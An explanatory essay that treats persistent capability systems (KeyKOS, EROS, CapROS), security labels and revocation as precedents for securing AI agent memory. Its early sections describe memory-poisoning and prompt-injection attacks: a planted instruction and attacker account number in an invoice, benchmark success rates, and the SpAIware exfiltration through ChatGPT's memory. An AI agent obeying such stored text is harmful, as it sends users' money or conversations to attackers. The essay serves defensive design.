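# Persistent capability systems and labeled databases as precedents for AI agent memory

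## What problem do persistent operating systems, labeled databases and agent memory share?

Agent memory is the text or structured records that an AI agent stores in one session and retrieves in a later one. The agent consists of a large language model, which proposes actions such as searching a mailbox or sending a payment, and ordinary program code, which carries them out. The model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent that has to remember last week's work needs a store outside the model. Operating systems and databases had lasting stores long before language models existed. A few of them kept the right to use an object, or a mark of its secrecy, for as long as the object existed, which makes them possible precedents for agent memory.

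*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes a two-day case. On Monday a user asks an agent to fetch an invoice from a supplier, Acme, and keep the details for later. The invoice contains an attacker's bank account number and an instruction meant for the agent, and the agent stores both. On Tuesday the user writes "pay the invoice we discussed yesterday". If the stored instruction reaches the model during planning, it can change what the agent does. If only the account number gets through, the agent can do exactly what the user asked and still send the money to the attacker.

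Monday's note raises five questions that any system with lasting state has to answer. The first is what survives a restart, which could be the text of the invoice, the user's permission to pay it, or both. The second is who may use the record on Tuesday. The third is where the account number came from and whether any trace of its origin remains. The fourth is what the record may influence, since a transfer can do far more harm than quoting the invoice back to the user. The fifth is when the record stops being valid. If Acme withdrew the invoice on Monday evening, the note would look the same on Tuesday morning.

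### Authority, capabilities and access-control lists

The attacker in this example has no access to the user's bank, but the agent does. *Paradigm Regained*, by Miller and Shapiro, distinguishes permission, which is what a program may do to the objects it can access directly, from authority, which covers every effect it can cause, including through other programs. If Alice may read a password file and Bob may not, but Alice sends Bob copies of the text, then Bob has authority to read the file even though his permissions have not changed. In the same way, an attacker whose account number ends up in a payment order has gained some authority over the user's money without any permission.

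Operating systems record permissions in two main ways. Miller, Yee and Shapiro, in *Capability Myths Demolished*, set them side by side with a small table of three users and three files:

| User | Password file | Private file "foo" | Message of the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | may read | may write | no access |
| Bob | may read | no access | may read |
| Carol | may read | may write | may read |

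An access-control list is one column of the table, stored with the file. The list for foo gives Alice and Carol the right to write. A capability system works by rows, so Alice holds one capability for reading the password file and another for writing foo. A capability is an unforgeable reference that names an object and authorizes the holder to use that object in stated ways. *Thinking About Capabilities* (Shapiro, 2004) traces the term to a 1966 paper by Dennis and Van Horn. The term is unrelated to the "capabilities" of an AI model, which are its skills.

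An access matrix records the same permissions whether it is stored by column, as access-control lists, or by row, as capabilities. Miller, Yee and Shapiro argue that the two differ once programs run, because their references point in opposite directions. An access-control list points from the file to its users, so a program that wants the file needs a separate way to name it, usually a string such as a path. A capability points from the program to the file, and gives the program both a name for the file and the right to use it.

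Two Unix commands that copy a file need different amounts of authority. In `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, cp receives two file names as strings. It must be able to open any file the user might name, so it needs all of the user's authority over files. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the command shell opens both files and passes cat the open references. Miller and Shapiro point out that these references are all the authority cat needs, although on today's systems it also runs with the rest of the user's authority.

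Names cause another problem when they come from someone else. A program that receives only a file name must avoid using its own authority to open a file that the sender had no right to access. This is usually called the confused deputy problem, the term used in the GNU project's documentation. An account number in an invoice is the same kind of name. The number is not evidence that whoever wrote it is owed money, and an agent that pays into the account uses the user's authority to do so.

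### Labels and the flow of information

A capability controls who can access an object, but not what happens to its contents after a program reads them. *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) addresses this problem by assigning every object to a security class and defining whether information may flow from one class to another. Later work mostly uses the term "label" instead. A confidentiality label records who may learn a piece of data, and an integrity label records how far the data may be trusted. With both kinds, data may flow only to places whose labels are at least as restrictive as its own.

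The smallest useful labeling scheme has two values for each kind of label. For confidentiality, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses L for public data and H for secret data, with L ⊑ H, where ⊑ means "may flow to". Public data may therefore enter a secret file, but not the reverse. For integrity, the paper uses T for trusted and U for untrusted, with T ⊑ U. This lets trusted data go anywhere but keeps untrusted data out of trusted places.

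When a program makes something new out of two pieces of data, the result needs a label too. It gets the join of the two labels, written ⊔, which is the least restrictive label that both inputs may flow to. With two values the interesting cases are L ⊔ H = H and T ⊔ U = U: one secret ingredient makes the result secret, and one untrusted ingredient makes it untrusted. Labels can also be finer. If a label is the set of people who may read a document, the join is the intersection of the sets, so a summary of one document open to A, B and C and another open to B, C and D is open only to B and C. (Girrens and Wang order integrity the other way up, with untrusted at the bottom, and take the greatest lower bound, or meet, of the integrity labels. The outcome is the same.)

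Denning derived these properties from consistency. If a program may copy *a* to *b* and then *b* to *c*, it must also be allowed to copy *a* directly to *c*; otherwise two permitted steps would have the same effect as a forbidden one. The label of *a + b* must be at least as restrictive as the label of *a*, because a program could set *b* to zero and recover *a*.

Denning also showed that information can flow without being copied. Suppose *b* starts at a nonzero value and a program runs `if a = 0 then b := 0`. Anyone who then reads *b* learns whether *a* was zero, even if the assignment never ran. She called this an implicit flow. Similarly, if an agent uses an invoice only to decide whether to pay, and takes none of the payment details from it, the invoice still influences the payment.

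In Tuesday's request, the user's message is labeled T and the invoice, which came from outside, is labeled U. A payment order that draws on both is labeled U, so a payment tool that accepts only T rejects it. This works even if nobody notices that the account is false. But the same rule also blocks an honest invoice from the same mailbox, so labeled systems need controlled exceptions. Endorsement raises the integrity label of data, normally after a check, and declassification removes a confidentiality restriction. Both require authorization.

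### How agents remember today

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes short-term memory, which ends with the session, from long-term memory, which is kept in a persistent store. Long-term memory can hold facts about the user or the environment, records of past actions and their outcomes, and procedures that the agent loads and follows when a similar task comes up. Procedures are the riskiest because they directly steer execution.

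*Memory in the LLM Era* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve existing memory systems using a common pattern of four stages. Extraction turns incoming messages into records. Some systems archive the raw message with a timestamp, while others have a model write a summary or extract subject-predicate-object triples for a graph. Management links, merges, updates or deletes records. Storage writes the result to the persistent store and maintains the indexes. Retrieval gives the model the records that seem relevant to the current query. Retrieval-augmented generation also fetches text for a model, but from outside document collections, whereas memory holds records from the agent's own interactions.

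Retrieval usually means a search by similarity. An embedding model converts a piece of text into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that texts with related meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) gives the score of a stored entry *mᵢ* for a query *q* as

Score(q, mᵢ) = wᵢ · cos(v_q, vᵢ)

Here v_q is the query's vector and vᵢ is the vector of the entry's key, which is typically the earlier query that the entry answered. The cosine measures how closely the two vectors align. The weight wᵢ, between 0 and 1, represents the entry's importance; conventional systems set it to 1 for every entry. The entries with the highest scores then go, alongside the new query, into the model's context, which is the text from which it produces its next output.

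This approach is nearly universal. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey, treats nearness in the embedding space as the foundation of vector memory, and eleven of the twelve systems that Wu and colleagues list search by vector, some in combination with keywords or graph links. The formula favors entries on similar subjects. It has no term for who wrote an entry, who may read it or whether it is still in force, unless a designer includes one of these in the weight. "The invoice we discussed yesterday" is close in meaning to Monday's note, so the search returns the note, as designed.

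Agent memory systems partly address validity when they manage stored records. Ten of the twelve systems update existing records, and five remove records that are obsolete, redundant or of little use. Some graph-based systems, such as Zep, can also record when a fact stopped being true. In several designs, though, a language model resolves conflicts between entries, so whether a new record replaces an old one depends on how the model interprets both.

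### One channel for instructions and data

The retrieved note is added to a context that already contains the developer's instructions, the user's request and tool output. The model processes all of it as a single sequence of tokens, which are words and word fragments. Dash and colleagues explain that this sequence has no structural division between instructions and data. The model can therefore follow a sentence from a web page as an instruction if it looks like a command.

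Conventional software already has defenses against this confusion. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) cites processors that can mark parts of memory as non-executable, and prepared statements, which keep a database query separate from the values a user types into it. Agent developers can put markers around untrusted text, but the paper reports that persistent attackers have kept getting past them. The model has to interpret these markers like any other text, whereas a processor enforces a non-executable mark regardless of what the program contains.

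In prompt injection, an attacker exploits the shared channel by placing text in the model's input that makes the model depart from its task. The attacker can submit the text to the model (direct injection) or plant it in an email, web page, file or tool output that the agent will read later (indirect injection). The instruction in Acme's invoice is an indirect injection. The false account number contains no instruction, so a filter that searches for suspicious instructions would not flag it. Girrens and Wang treat it as an attack on the flow of data, which can succeed even when the agent's plan is exactly what the user intended.

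Memory gives both attacks more time. An ordinary injection works only while it is in the context, but an attack on memory needs only one successful write. Dash and colleagues tested such attacks on two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, and measured an average success rate of 50.46 percent. They counted an attack as successful if the attacker's content or a paraphrase of it ended up in the store. Agents that wrote and retrieved memories more aggressively were easier to exploit. For comparison, *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for such attacks, describes an agent without memory, which may leak one invoice when it follows a planted instruction. The benchmark's results vary substantially between memory designs, so the damage depends partly on engineering choices outside the model.

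The danger also exists outside benchmarks. SpAIware, one of the real attacks that *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyzes, used the "Memories" feature of the ChatGPT app for macOS. The app stored malicious instructions from an untrusted document or website in its memory. From then on, it sent the user's conversations to the attacker's server by loading an invisible image whose web address contained the data.

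### Why older systems are candidates

That paper argues that engineers should treat the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs, and enforce security in the code outside the model. For agents, this means a trusted runtime, which is ordinary code that executes the model's tool calls and can refuse them. If the paper is right, the natural places to look for designs are systems that kept long-lived state for untrusted programs.

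*The KeyKOS Nanokernel Architecture*, by Bomberger, Frantz and colleagues, describes an operating system, in production use from 1983, that restored running programs after a power failure and treated possession of a "key", its word for a capability, as authority to use the object. EROS, a later system, had the same kind of persistence. According to the GNU Hurd documentation, its processes and capabilities survived a reboot, whereas Unix preserves only files and directories. These two systems are most relevant to what survives a restart and who may use it afterwards. IFDB, a database that stored a security label with every row and enforced it on every query, is relevant to what a stored record may influence. SPA, a recent design for agents, adopts the idea of a labeled database and keeps the results of earlier requests together with their labels.

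It is uncertain how well these precedents fit agent memory, which is mostly prose that a model can quote, shorten or blend with other prose before storing it again. In KeyKOS, only the kernel, the privileged core of the system, could read the bits inside a key, so no program could write one for itself. A database row has fixed boundaries, so a label can stay attached to it. An agent's tasks are also less predictable than a phone app's. The app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs in advance, whereas an agent receives its task in ordinary language and may find further instructions along the way.

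## How did KeyKOS and EROS keep capabilities valid across a restart?

A KeyKOS program that held a key before a power failure still held it afterwards, because KeyKOS stored the key on disk with the program and the object the key named. On Unix, only files and directories survive a restart, so a restarted program has to reopen each file by name and pass the permission check again. KeyKOS programs did not have to do this. KeyKOS was built for Tymshare, which sold computer time to customers who did not trust one another. Bomberger and colleagues list uninterrupted 24-hour service as one of its three original requirements.

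### Pages, nodes and the stateless kernel

KeyKOS stored data and keys in separate kinds of object. A page held 4,096 bytes of data, and a node held 16 keys. A program could write any data into a page, but no pattern of bits in a page counted as a key. To put a key into a node, the program had to ask the kernel to copy a key the program already held. Only the kernel could see a key's bits, with one exception that Hardy (1985) mentions in *KeyKOS Architecture*. An object called Keybits returned a bit pattern characteristic of a given key, which programs used to keep lists of keys in order. Programs could not use this pattern to forge a key, because creating one remained a privileged operation.

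Everything else consisted of pages and nodes. A file was a tree of nodes with pages as its leaves, as was a running program's memory. A process, which KeyKOS called a domain, also consisted of nodes. These held up to 16 keys for the program's own use, a key to its memory, and a key to a "meter", which entitled it to processor time. They also held the contents of the processor's registers, stored as keys that designated only a number.

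The kernel kept no important information solely in its own working memory. It built private tables, for example to translate memory addresses quickly, but it could discard them at any time and rebuild them from the pages and nodes. Bomberger and colleagues call this a stateless kernel. The kernel also had no queue of undelivered messages. A message was delivered as soon as it was sent, or else the sender waited, so a message could never be in transit during a checkpoint.

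Programs that were waiting for an answer survived too. When one program called another, the kernel created a "resume key" that the recipient used to reply. The key was stored in the recipient's slots like any other, so the recipient could still reply after a restart.

Shapiro, Farber and Smith (1996), in *Consistency Management in the EROS Kernel*, explain how a key could move between memory and disk and still refer to the same object. On disk, an EROS key contained the object's type, a permanent identifier and a version number that let the kernel reject keys to destroyed objects. When a program first used the key, the kernel fetched the object if necessary and changed the key into a form that led directly to the copy in memory. The kernel reversed this change before writing the node that held the key back to disk. The stored key therefore did not depend on its object's location in memory,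 and the kernel handled its first use after a crash like any other first use.

This is why a key needed no new login or permission check after a restart. Holding the key was all the system required, both before and after the crash. But this also meant that a restart did not prompt anyone to review whether the program should still have the key. On a conventional system, a program has to reopen its files by name after a restart, and the system checks each request against the current access list, including any changes made in the meantime. In KeyKOS, somebody had to withdraw the key deliberately to end the program's access.

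### How a checkpoint works

Keys on disk are useful only if the objects around them are in a matching state. If the kernel had saved a node at noon and the page it referred to at five past, the two might not have belonged together. KeyKOS therefore saved the whole system as it stood at one instant. Bomberger and colleagues describe the following sequence, which ran every few minutes:

1. The kernel briefly suspends all processes.
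2. It sweeps through memory to find the pages that have changed. It writes nothing to disk during the sweep, which keeps the pause short.
3. The processes resume, and the kernel writes the changed pages to one of two disk regions reserved for checkpoints.
4. Once the last write has finished, the checkpoint is complete, and the other region becomes the one for the next checkpoint.
5. In the background, the kernel copies the saved pages from the first region to their permanent places on disk, which the developers call home locations. This copying is known as migration.

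If the power fails during step 3, the system restarts from the previous checkpoint, which is still intact. If it fails during step 5, the new checkpoint is already complete, and the kernel can repeat the migration. KeyKOS adjusted the interval between checkpoints so that migration always finished before the next checkpoint.

A checkpointing system must mark exactly when a new checkpoint replaces the old one. CapROS, a continuation of EROS led by KeyKOS developer Charles Landau, uses a small header at a fixed place on the disk. CapROS's *The Checkpoint Mechanism* explains that the system writes the header last and alternates between two locations, so a failed write can damage only the older header. On restart, the system uses the valid header with the highest number.

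Each header ends with a field for detecting an incomplete write. The developers learned that they needed one on IBM's System/370. If the connection to the disk failed partway through a write, the disk controller could fill the rest of the block with the last byte received and add a correct hardware check code, so the hardware check would not have detected a corrupted header.

KeyKOS saves processes along with data, so a program can complete an update after a restart even if the checkpoint was taken partway through it. Suppose a program moves $100 between two accounts whose balances are on different pages. At 10:00, KeyKOS takes a checkpoint just after the program reduces the first balance. The program increases the second a moment later, and at 10:03 the power fails. The checkpoint contains the reduced first balance and the old second balance. In an ordinary file system, this would leave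 the file damaged, with $100 missing and no running program to correct it. The KeyKOS checkpoint also contains the program, stopped between its two writes, so after the restart the program makes the second write and the accounts balance without any recovery code.

This works as long as nobody outside the machine has relied on anything that happened after 10:00. If a customer asked for a transfer at 10:01 and received a confirmation, the restarted system would have no record of either. For such cases KeyKOS offered journaling, which let a program save a particular page to permanent storage immediately. The kernel appended the page to the latest completed checkpoint. After a restart, the page had its newer contents, while everything else went back to 10:00.

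A program that asked for a page to be journaled had to make sure the page was still consistent with the older state around it, because the kernel did not check. A database on KeyKOS therefore needed its own recovery logic. Bomberger and colleagues report that journaling became more efficient as the load increased, because a single page write could then commit several transactions.

### The KeyKOS figures

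The published figures for KeyKOS come mostly from the people who built and sold it. Bomberger and colleagues report that it was first used in production in January 1983, on an IBM 4341 mainframe, and claim that several such machines ran for more than three years across power failures "without a logical interruption of service". They say a restart typically took under 30 seconds. The version they describe had about 20,000 lines of C and fewer than 2,000 lines of assembly code, and could run in as little as 100 kilobytes of memory.

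Key Logic, the company behind KeyKOS, also publicly demonstrated recovery from power loss at UniForum in 1990. Whenever someone asked, its staff unplugged their Unix system running on top of KeyKOS. Within 30 seconds of the power coming back, the system was working again with the same windows on the screen.

The paper claims that an interruption typically lost only the last few seconds of keyboard input. That is hard to reconcile with checkpoints several minutes apart, and the paper later accepts the loss of a few minutes' work as tolerable for most applications. The mechanism implies the larger figure, at least for work that a running program cannot repeat by itself.

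The KeyKOS developers reported that their Unix opened and closed files only about a quarter as fast as Mach 2.5, a rival system, on the same hardware, because they had made each file's administrative record a separate process. Their Unix created and ended processes 6.4 times as fast as Mach 2.5.

### What EROS changed

Jonathan Shapiro began EROS as a new implementation of the KeyKOS design, with the approval of its architects. *Design Evolution of the EROS Single-Level Store* (Shapiro and Adams, 2002) introduces the idea behind both systems by imagining a machine that never crashes. Such a machine would need no file system, because the whole disk could serve as an extension of memory. A single-level store lets programs treat memory as permanent in this way, and checkpoints let the system recover when a real machine crashes.

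Their paper also describes how the kernel keeps a snapshot intact once processes are running again. When it takes the snapshot, the kernel marks every changed object "copy on write". If a program then modifies one of these objects, the program gets a new copy, and the old contents stay unchanged until they are on disk. The kernel also reserves room in the checkpoint area before it lets a program change an object, so a checkpoint cannot run out of disk space halfway through.

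EROS's original disk layout, inherited from KeyKOS, divided the disk into fixed ranges for pages and for nodes. Nobody could tell in advance how many of each a system would need, so the developers kept readjusting the proportions. From 1997, any disk block could hold either pages or nodes.

EROS also tried to avoid saving a damaged state. In their 1999 slides on the system, Shapiro, Smith and Farber list consistency checks that run before a snapshot and describe a kernel that stops as soon as it detects an error. Halting before the snapshot loses a few minutes of work, whereas an error saved in the snapshot would return after every restart.

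In *EROS*, Shapiro, Smith and Farber (1999) used small timing tests to compare similar operations in EROS and Linux. They concluded that the times were "generally comparable", though many people had expected a system like this to be slow. The values below are from their slides. The tests ran on a 400 MHz Pentium II with 192 megabytes of memory, and lower numbers are better.

| Operation | Linux | EROS |
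|---|---|---|
| Simplest possible call to the kernel | 0.7 µs | 1.6 µs |
| Handling a page fault (access to memory not yet mapped) | 67 µs | 3.67 µs |
| Giving a program more memory | 31.74 µs | 20.42 µs |
| Switching between processes | 1.26 µs | 1.19 µs |
| Creating a process | 1.92 ms | 0.664 ms |
| Sending a gigabyte through a pipe (a channel between two programs) | 3.85 s | 3.56 s |
| Delay of a pipe | 8.34 µs | 5.66 µs |

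EROS was slower only at the simplest call. The page-fault figure for Linux comes from an older version, 2.0.34, because a temporary fault in the then-current 2.2 series slowed this operation. Larry McVoy, who created the lmbench test suite that inspired these measurements, accused the EROS team in *Benchmarks* (2022) of copying his tests to get around lmbench's reporting rules. Timings of single operations are also weak evidence about whole applications, and three years after these measurements, Shapiro and Adams wrote that EROS was not yet running application code.

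*EROS checkpointing and memory management* (Shapiro, 1999) puts the checkpoint pause at about 50 milliseconds every five minutes. That is one part in 6,000 of the running time, not counting the disk writes that follow.

Shapiro and Adams estimate disk performance from the behavior of KeyKOS, where more than 85 percent of disk reads came from the small checkpoint area and at least half of all changed objects changed again or disappeared before migration. They calculate that writing 400 kilobytes of small files to a disk of their day would take about 138 milliseconds, including migration, compared with 231 for a conventional file system. They stress that they did not measure these times.

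This scheme works badly for some programs. In June 1999 Iain McClatchie, a chip designer, described one of his programs to Shapiro. It used 100 megabytes of memory and overwrote that memory almost a thousand times in ten minutes. Because a snapshot must preserve the old version of every page the program changes, he expected the program either to need twice the memory or to stall for 10 to 15 seconds at each checkpoint. In *Re: Questions about EROS*, Shapiro (1999) agreed that this was a real problem and suggested longer intervals between checkpoints or more memory, but added that EROS was not designed for such programs.

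Newer hardware has made checkpoints much faster. In 2023, Wu, Dong, Mo and Chen presented TreeSLS, a small kernel that organizes the state of the whole system as a tree of capabilities. It uses non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents without power, so it does not have to move snapshots to a separate disk. They report that a checkpoint of the whole system takes around 100 microseconds and that the system can take one every millisecond with reasonable overhead for applications. At that rate, a crash would lose about a millisecond of work, whereas a crash in KeyKOS could lose minutes.

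### Keys to things that do not persist

Some parts of a system cannot be restored from a checkpoint. The disk driver, for example, must be running before the system can load anything from disk, so it has to start from scratch at each restart. KeyKOS and the early versions of EROS kept device drivers inside the kernel. CapROS runs nearly all of them as ordinary processes outside it, so its developers had to decide what happens when a persistent program uses a driver that loses all its state at each restart. The design notes in CapROS's *Persistence, Non-persistence, and Device Drivers* describe what they decided.

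On every restart, CapROS rescinds all keys that persistent objects hold to non-persistent ones. Suppose a persistent program holds a key to the driver of a USB mouse. After a restart, the driver is back in its initial state. If the old key still worked, the program might continue an exchange that the new driver has no record of. CapROS rescinds the old keys by giving the restarted drivers higher version numbers than any old key contains.

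The program detects this the next time it tries to use its key, and must then start whatever recovery it needs. Meanwhile, once the driver has recognized the mouse, it sends a new key to NPLink, a persistent process that passes the key to the right client.

Restarts are harder to handle when a program has called a driver and is waiting for a reply, because the driver holds the resume key for the answer. If the system restarts then, the driver loses the key and the program would wait forever. To prevent this, the kernel searches the drivers' nodes at each checkpoint for resume keys to persistent processes. It saves each waiting process so that, after a restart, its call returns with a special code that indicates the restart.

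The program cannot determine from the code whether the driver did the work. The device may have carried out part of the request before the checkpoint and the rest between the checkpoint and the crash. CapROS can restore its own state but not that of a printer or a network card. The notes describe this uncertainty as unavoidable and leave the calling program to handle it.

CapROS drops all other keys that a driver held to persistent programs, without notice. A program expecting the driver to contact it may then wait in vain. The developers accept this because a lost key can cause a program to fail but cannot give anyone more authority.

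Keys therefore survive a restart only between objects that persist together. CapROS treats a key that crosses into the non-persistent part of the system as out of date, so the holder must obtain a new one. The program needs code to handle this, much as a Unix program needs code to reopen its files.

### Payments that happen twice

Alan Cox, a leading Linux developer, anticipated this kind of problem in June 1999, after Eric Raymond had praised EROS on the Linux kernel mailing list. In *Re: Some very thought-provoking ideas about OS architecture*, Cox (1999) imagined a program that sends a payment order for $10,000 over a serial line. The system takes a checkpoint just after the program has sent "$1". The program then sends the four zeros, and the machine crashes. After the restart, the program continues from the checkpoint and sends the four zeros again, so the bank receives an order for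 $100,000,000.

Nothing has gone wrong inside the machine. The program resumed exactly where the checkpoint had left it, which is the same behavior that saved the two-page file update. In that case the restart restored the second page's old contents along with the program, but here it did not restore the bank's earlier state.

Journaling can narrow the gap, since the program could commit a record of each order before sending it. But if the crash comes between recording the order and sending it, the program still has to ask the bank whether the order arrived. TreeSLS instead holds back outgoing messages until a checkpoint has saved the state that produced them. With a checkpoint every millisecond, the delay is small. On KeyKOS, the same policy would have made a remote user wait minutes for each response.

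Cox's second example, which he described as an old one from the real world, was a pay-per-view television box that checks the viewer's credit every quarter of an hour and deducts the charge. A viewer who switches the box off for four seconds around each quarter hour never pays, because the box misses the moment for charging and then resumes as if nothing had happened.

The later CapROS design does not store when sleeping processes should wake, so after a restart it wakes all of them with the restart code. A billing program could at least take that code as a signal to check the clock.

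Cox concluded from these cases that many objects in a persistent system would still need code to handle checkpoints and restarts. The CapROS notes support his conclusion for programs that deal with the outside world. A program that works only with other persistent objects does not need such code.

### Damaged stores and faulty programs

Cox's main objection concerned errors in the store itself. He asked how anyone would clean up if 1 percent of the objects were lost, and what would do the job of file system repair tools if a disk crash destroyed 20 percent. He thought a persistent system could have such tools, but only by taking on all the complexity of a file system again.

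In his first reply, *Re: Fw: Some very thought-provoking ideas about OS architecture* (1999), Shapiro agreed with many of Cox's thoughts about indexing and consistency but denied that they made EROS a bad design. He promised a separate note on persistence. Cox answered the same evening that he did not consider EROS a bad concept and only had questions about how well it worked.

Two days later, Shapiro explained in his message on checkpointing why EROS saves the whole machine. Cox had argued that it is hard to save a group of related objects consistently, and Shapiro agreed. The system has to track which objects depend on each other, either continuously or by searching for the connections afterwards, and those connections may cross subsystems. Saving everything in one snapshot removes the need to track them. This works well for keeping objects consistent after a power failure, but it does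 not deal with a store that has lost a fifth of its objects.

These systems did protect against losing objects in the first place. KeyKOS kept at least two copies of every node on disk and could also write checkpoints to magnetic tape or to a standby machine. Some versions of EROS could mirror objects on several disks. If no copy survives, the system may not restart at all. CapROS, for example, will not restart until every disk that holds the latest version of an object awaiting migration, or the directories needed to find it, is available.

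Capabilities make it harder to recover from lost storage. When a file system loses a directory, an administrator can often find the orphaned files, rename them and reset their permissions. In KeyKOS, all keys were in nodes, so losing a node also meant losing its record of who had been allowed to do what. The storage allocator could issue new keys for the surviving nodes, but someone would have had to work out which programs should receive them.

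A store can also be physically undamaged but hold a program that has gone wrong. McClatchie raised this problem in the same message as his question about memory. He used a chip-layout editor called MAGIC, which crashed every month or two, but he had little trouble keeping hundreds of layouts intact. He attributed this to the editor keeping a fast, complicated and easily corrupted version of each layout in memory and a simple text version on disk. After a crash, he started a fresh editor and loaded the text. A persistent system would instead bring back the old editor with its corrupted memory, so he asked how such systems limit the damage from software errors.

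Shapiro replied that he had never taken seriously the idea that persistence removes the need to convert data into a simpler form for storage. He thought MAGIC's files were safe because the editor's stray pointers couldn't reach them and because a simple format is more likely to be correct. KeyKOS could provide both protections. Its "file" was a separate, carefully written process, and an editor could damage the contents only by sending it bad data. A programmer who wants this protection still has to divide the application into separate processes and decide what goes into the file. As McClatchie had pointed out, this is part of the work that persistence was supposed to save.

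The checks that EROS ran before a snapshot can't replace this division. They can find a kernel structure that breaks the kernel's rules, but not a wrong account balance or a misleading instruction, which the kernel handles as ordinary data. Bomberger and colleagues make a similarly limited claim for the KeyKOS checkpoint, which was meant to protect against power failures, most kernel bugs and detected hardware errors. On most computers, a restart gets rid of a faulty or compromised program unless it has left something on the disk, but a KeyKOS application ran until someone explicitly removed it and came back after a power failure with all of its keys.

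## How could a capability that never expires be taken back?

The keys in KeyKOS and EROS had no expiry date. A program could copy any key it held, and the copies still worked after every restart. Trust between the people who run the programs can end while the keys still work. Redell (1974), in *Naming and Protection in Extendible Operating Systems*, mentions an employee who leaves a company and a renter who is late with a bill.

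In Redell's simplest case, program A gives program B a copy of its key to an object. If A later decides that B should only be able to read the object, it can send B a weaker key, but B can keep the old one. B may also have copied the key and passed some copies on, and A has no list of who holds them. *Security in KeyKOS*, by Rajunas, Hardy and colleagues, describes a planned "security administrator" with a database of the connections between objects, but only a prototype of the database existed at the time.

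Redell considered searching for the copies. If A had complete control over B, it could go through B's memory and delete them. But B might move its keys around during the search, and copies might already have reached programs outside A's control. Searching the whole system would mean stopping everything else. Other designers had proposed keys that nobody could copy, but Redell thought these would be "virtually useless" because a program could not pass one along when it called another program. KeyKOS and EROS let programs copy keys freely and could make a copy stop working wherever it was.

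### Destroying the object

The simplest way to void every key to an object was to destroy the object. But the system would later reuse the same disk space, and if an old key still led there, its holder could read whatever the next owner stored.

EROS used a version number in each key to stop old keys from working after a page or node changed owners. Each page or node stored an allocation count, the number of times the system had allocated it, and each key stored the count from when the system issued that key. Suppose a node's count is 7, and so is the number in every key to it. When the owner gives the node back, the system raises the count to 8, and the next owner receives a key with the number 8. If someone then tries an old key, the kernel compares 7 with 8, rejects the request and replaces the key with a null key, which gives no authority. Shapiro and colleagues call this rescinding the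 object.

The old keys became useless immediately, even if some of them stayed on disk for years. Every copy of an old key had the same wrong count, so the kernel could replace each one when it next came across it, without having to find them all first.

This works only if the count never returns to an earlier value. In the 1996 design the count was 48 bits long, so even if the system reallocated the same node a thousand times a second, it would take almost 9,000 years for the count to return to zero.

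Destroying the object cuts off everyone, including people who should have kept their access. Redell describes a less destructive method in which the owner gives the object a new identifier. Existing keys stop working, but the contents stay in place and the owner receives a key with the new identifier. The owner then has to know which programs should still have access and send each of them a new key.

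### Reclaiming a space bank

In KeyKOS, programs obtained pages and nodes from other programs called space banks. A program could return storage one piece at a time, and Hardy reports that a bank could also reclaim all the storage it had ever supplied. A user could create subordinate banks, each with its own limit, that drew storage from the parent bank.

A company could have used this to end a contractor's work. If the contractor's programs got all their storage from one subordinate bank, the company could have reclaimed that bank and destroyed everything the programs had built, without first listing it. This would also have destroyed the running programs, which consisted of nodes too, and the keys in those nodes' slots.

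It would not have covered keys that had already left. Suppose the company had given the contractor a key to a customer file whose storage came from a different bank, and the contractor had passed a copy to a program elsewhere. Both the file and that program would survive the reclamation, so the copy would still work. (This follows from how the banks worked; Hardy does not discuss the case.)

A program outside the bank might also be waiting for an answer from one of the destroyed programs. The CapROS design notes report that KeyKOS answered such callers when it reclaimed a bank, so they wouldn't wait forever. The CapROS developers thought their own banks should do the same.

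### Keys that work once

The resume key, which a program used to answer a caller, was the one common kind of key that lapsed without anyone withdrawing it. The program could copy the key or give it to another program to answer in its place. As soon as any holder used a copy, the kernel replaced all the others with null keys, so the caller got only one answer per call.

A resume key lapsed when it was used, but it had no time limit. If nobody answered, the key stayed valid across restarts and the caller kept waiting. The method also suits only authority that the grantor wants used exactly once. A program that reads a ledger every day, for example, needs a key that survives its first use.

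### An intermediary that the grantor can disable

To withdraw lasting access from one program without affecting others, the grantor had to prepare before handing over the key. Redell starts with a small program he calls a caretaker. A keeps its own key to the ledger and creates the caretaker, which also has one. B receives a key to the caretaker, which passes B's requests on to the ledger. Rajunas and colleagues explain that a grantor in KeyKOS could similarly put an extra object between B and the ledger, and later destroy that object instead of the ledger.

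The following example uses the version in Miller and colleagues, in which the grantor keeps a separate reference for switching the intermediary off:

1. A creates an intermediary, gives it a key to the ledger, and keeps a key that can disable it.
2. A gives B a key to the intermediary. B sends its requests there, and the intermediary forwards them to the ledger.
3. B copies its key to C, and C starts to read the ledger through the same intermediary.
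4. A disables the intermediary, which drops its key to the ledger. The next request from B or C fails. A can still use the ledger through its own key.

A didn't need to know that C existed. B and C still hold their keys, but the keys now lead to an intermediary that can't reach anything.

If A had given B a direct key in step 2, B and C would both hold keys to the ledger itself. A could ask them to delete their keys but could not check whether they had. A could destroy the ledger or change its identifier, but that would also cut off the payroll program, which has its own key and still needs access. Adding an intermediary at this point would not help, because B and C could still use their keys to reach the ledger directly.

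In Redell's caretaker scheme, every access to the ledger requires a call to another program, which can take far longer than the access itself. B also has to call the ledger as a program instead of reading it as memory. Redell therefore replaced the caretaker with a link segment, a tiny piece of memory that holds only A's key. B gets a special key that the kernel follows through the link to the ledger without revealing A's key to B. If A weakens the key in the link to read-only, B's access becomes read-only at its next request.

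Links can form a chain. When B passes its access to C, B can add its own link, which lets B cut off C and A cut off both. The kernel allows only actions that every link in the chain permits. Redell worried about the overhead of following long chains and about mistakes that could turn a chain into a loop, so he proposed building revocation into the kernel. Miller and colleagues report that KeyKOS and EROS reduced the overhead by storing where a chain ended.

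An owner can also give someone else the right to disable access. In one of Redell's examples, the owner of a rented object lets a collection agency cut off a tenant who does not pay. If this right is itself a capability, the owner can later take it back from the agency. Redell's own system used a different design that was easier to build but did not let the owner take this right back.

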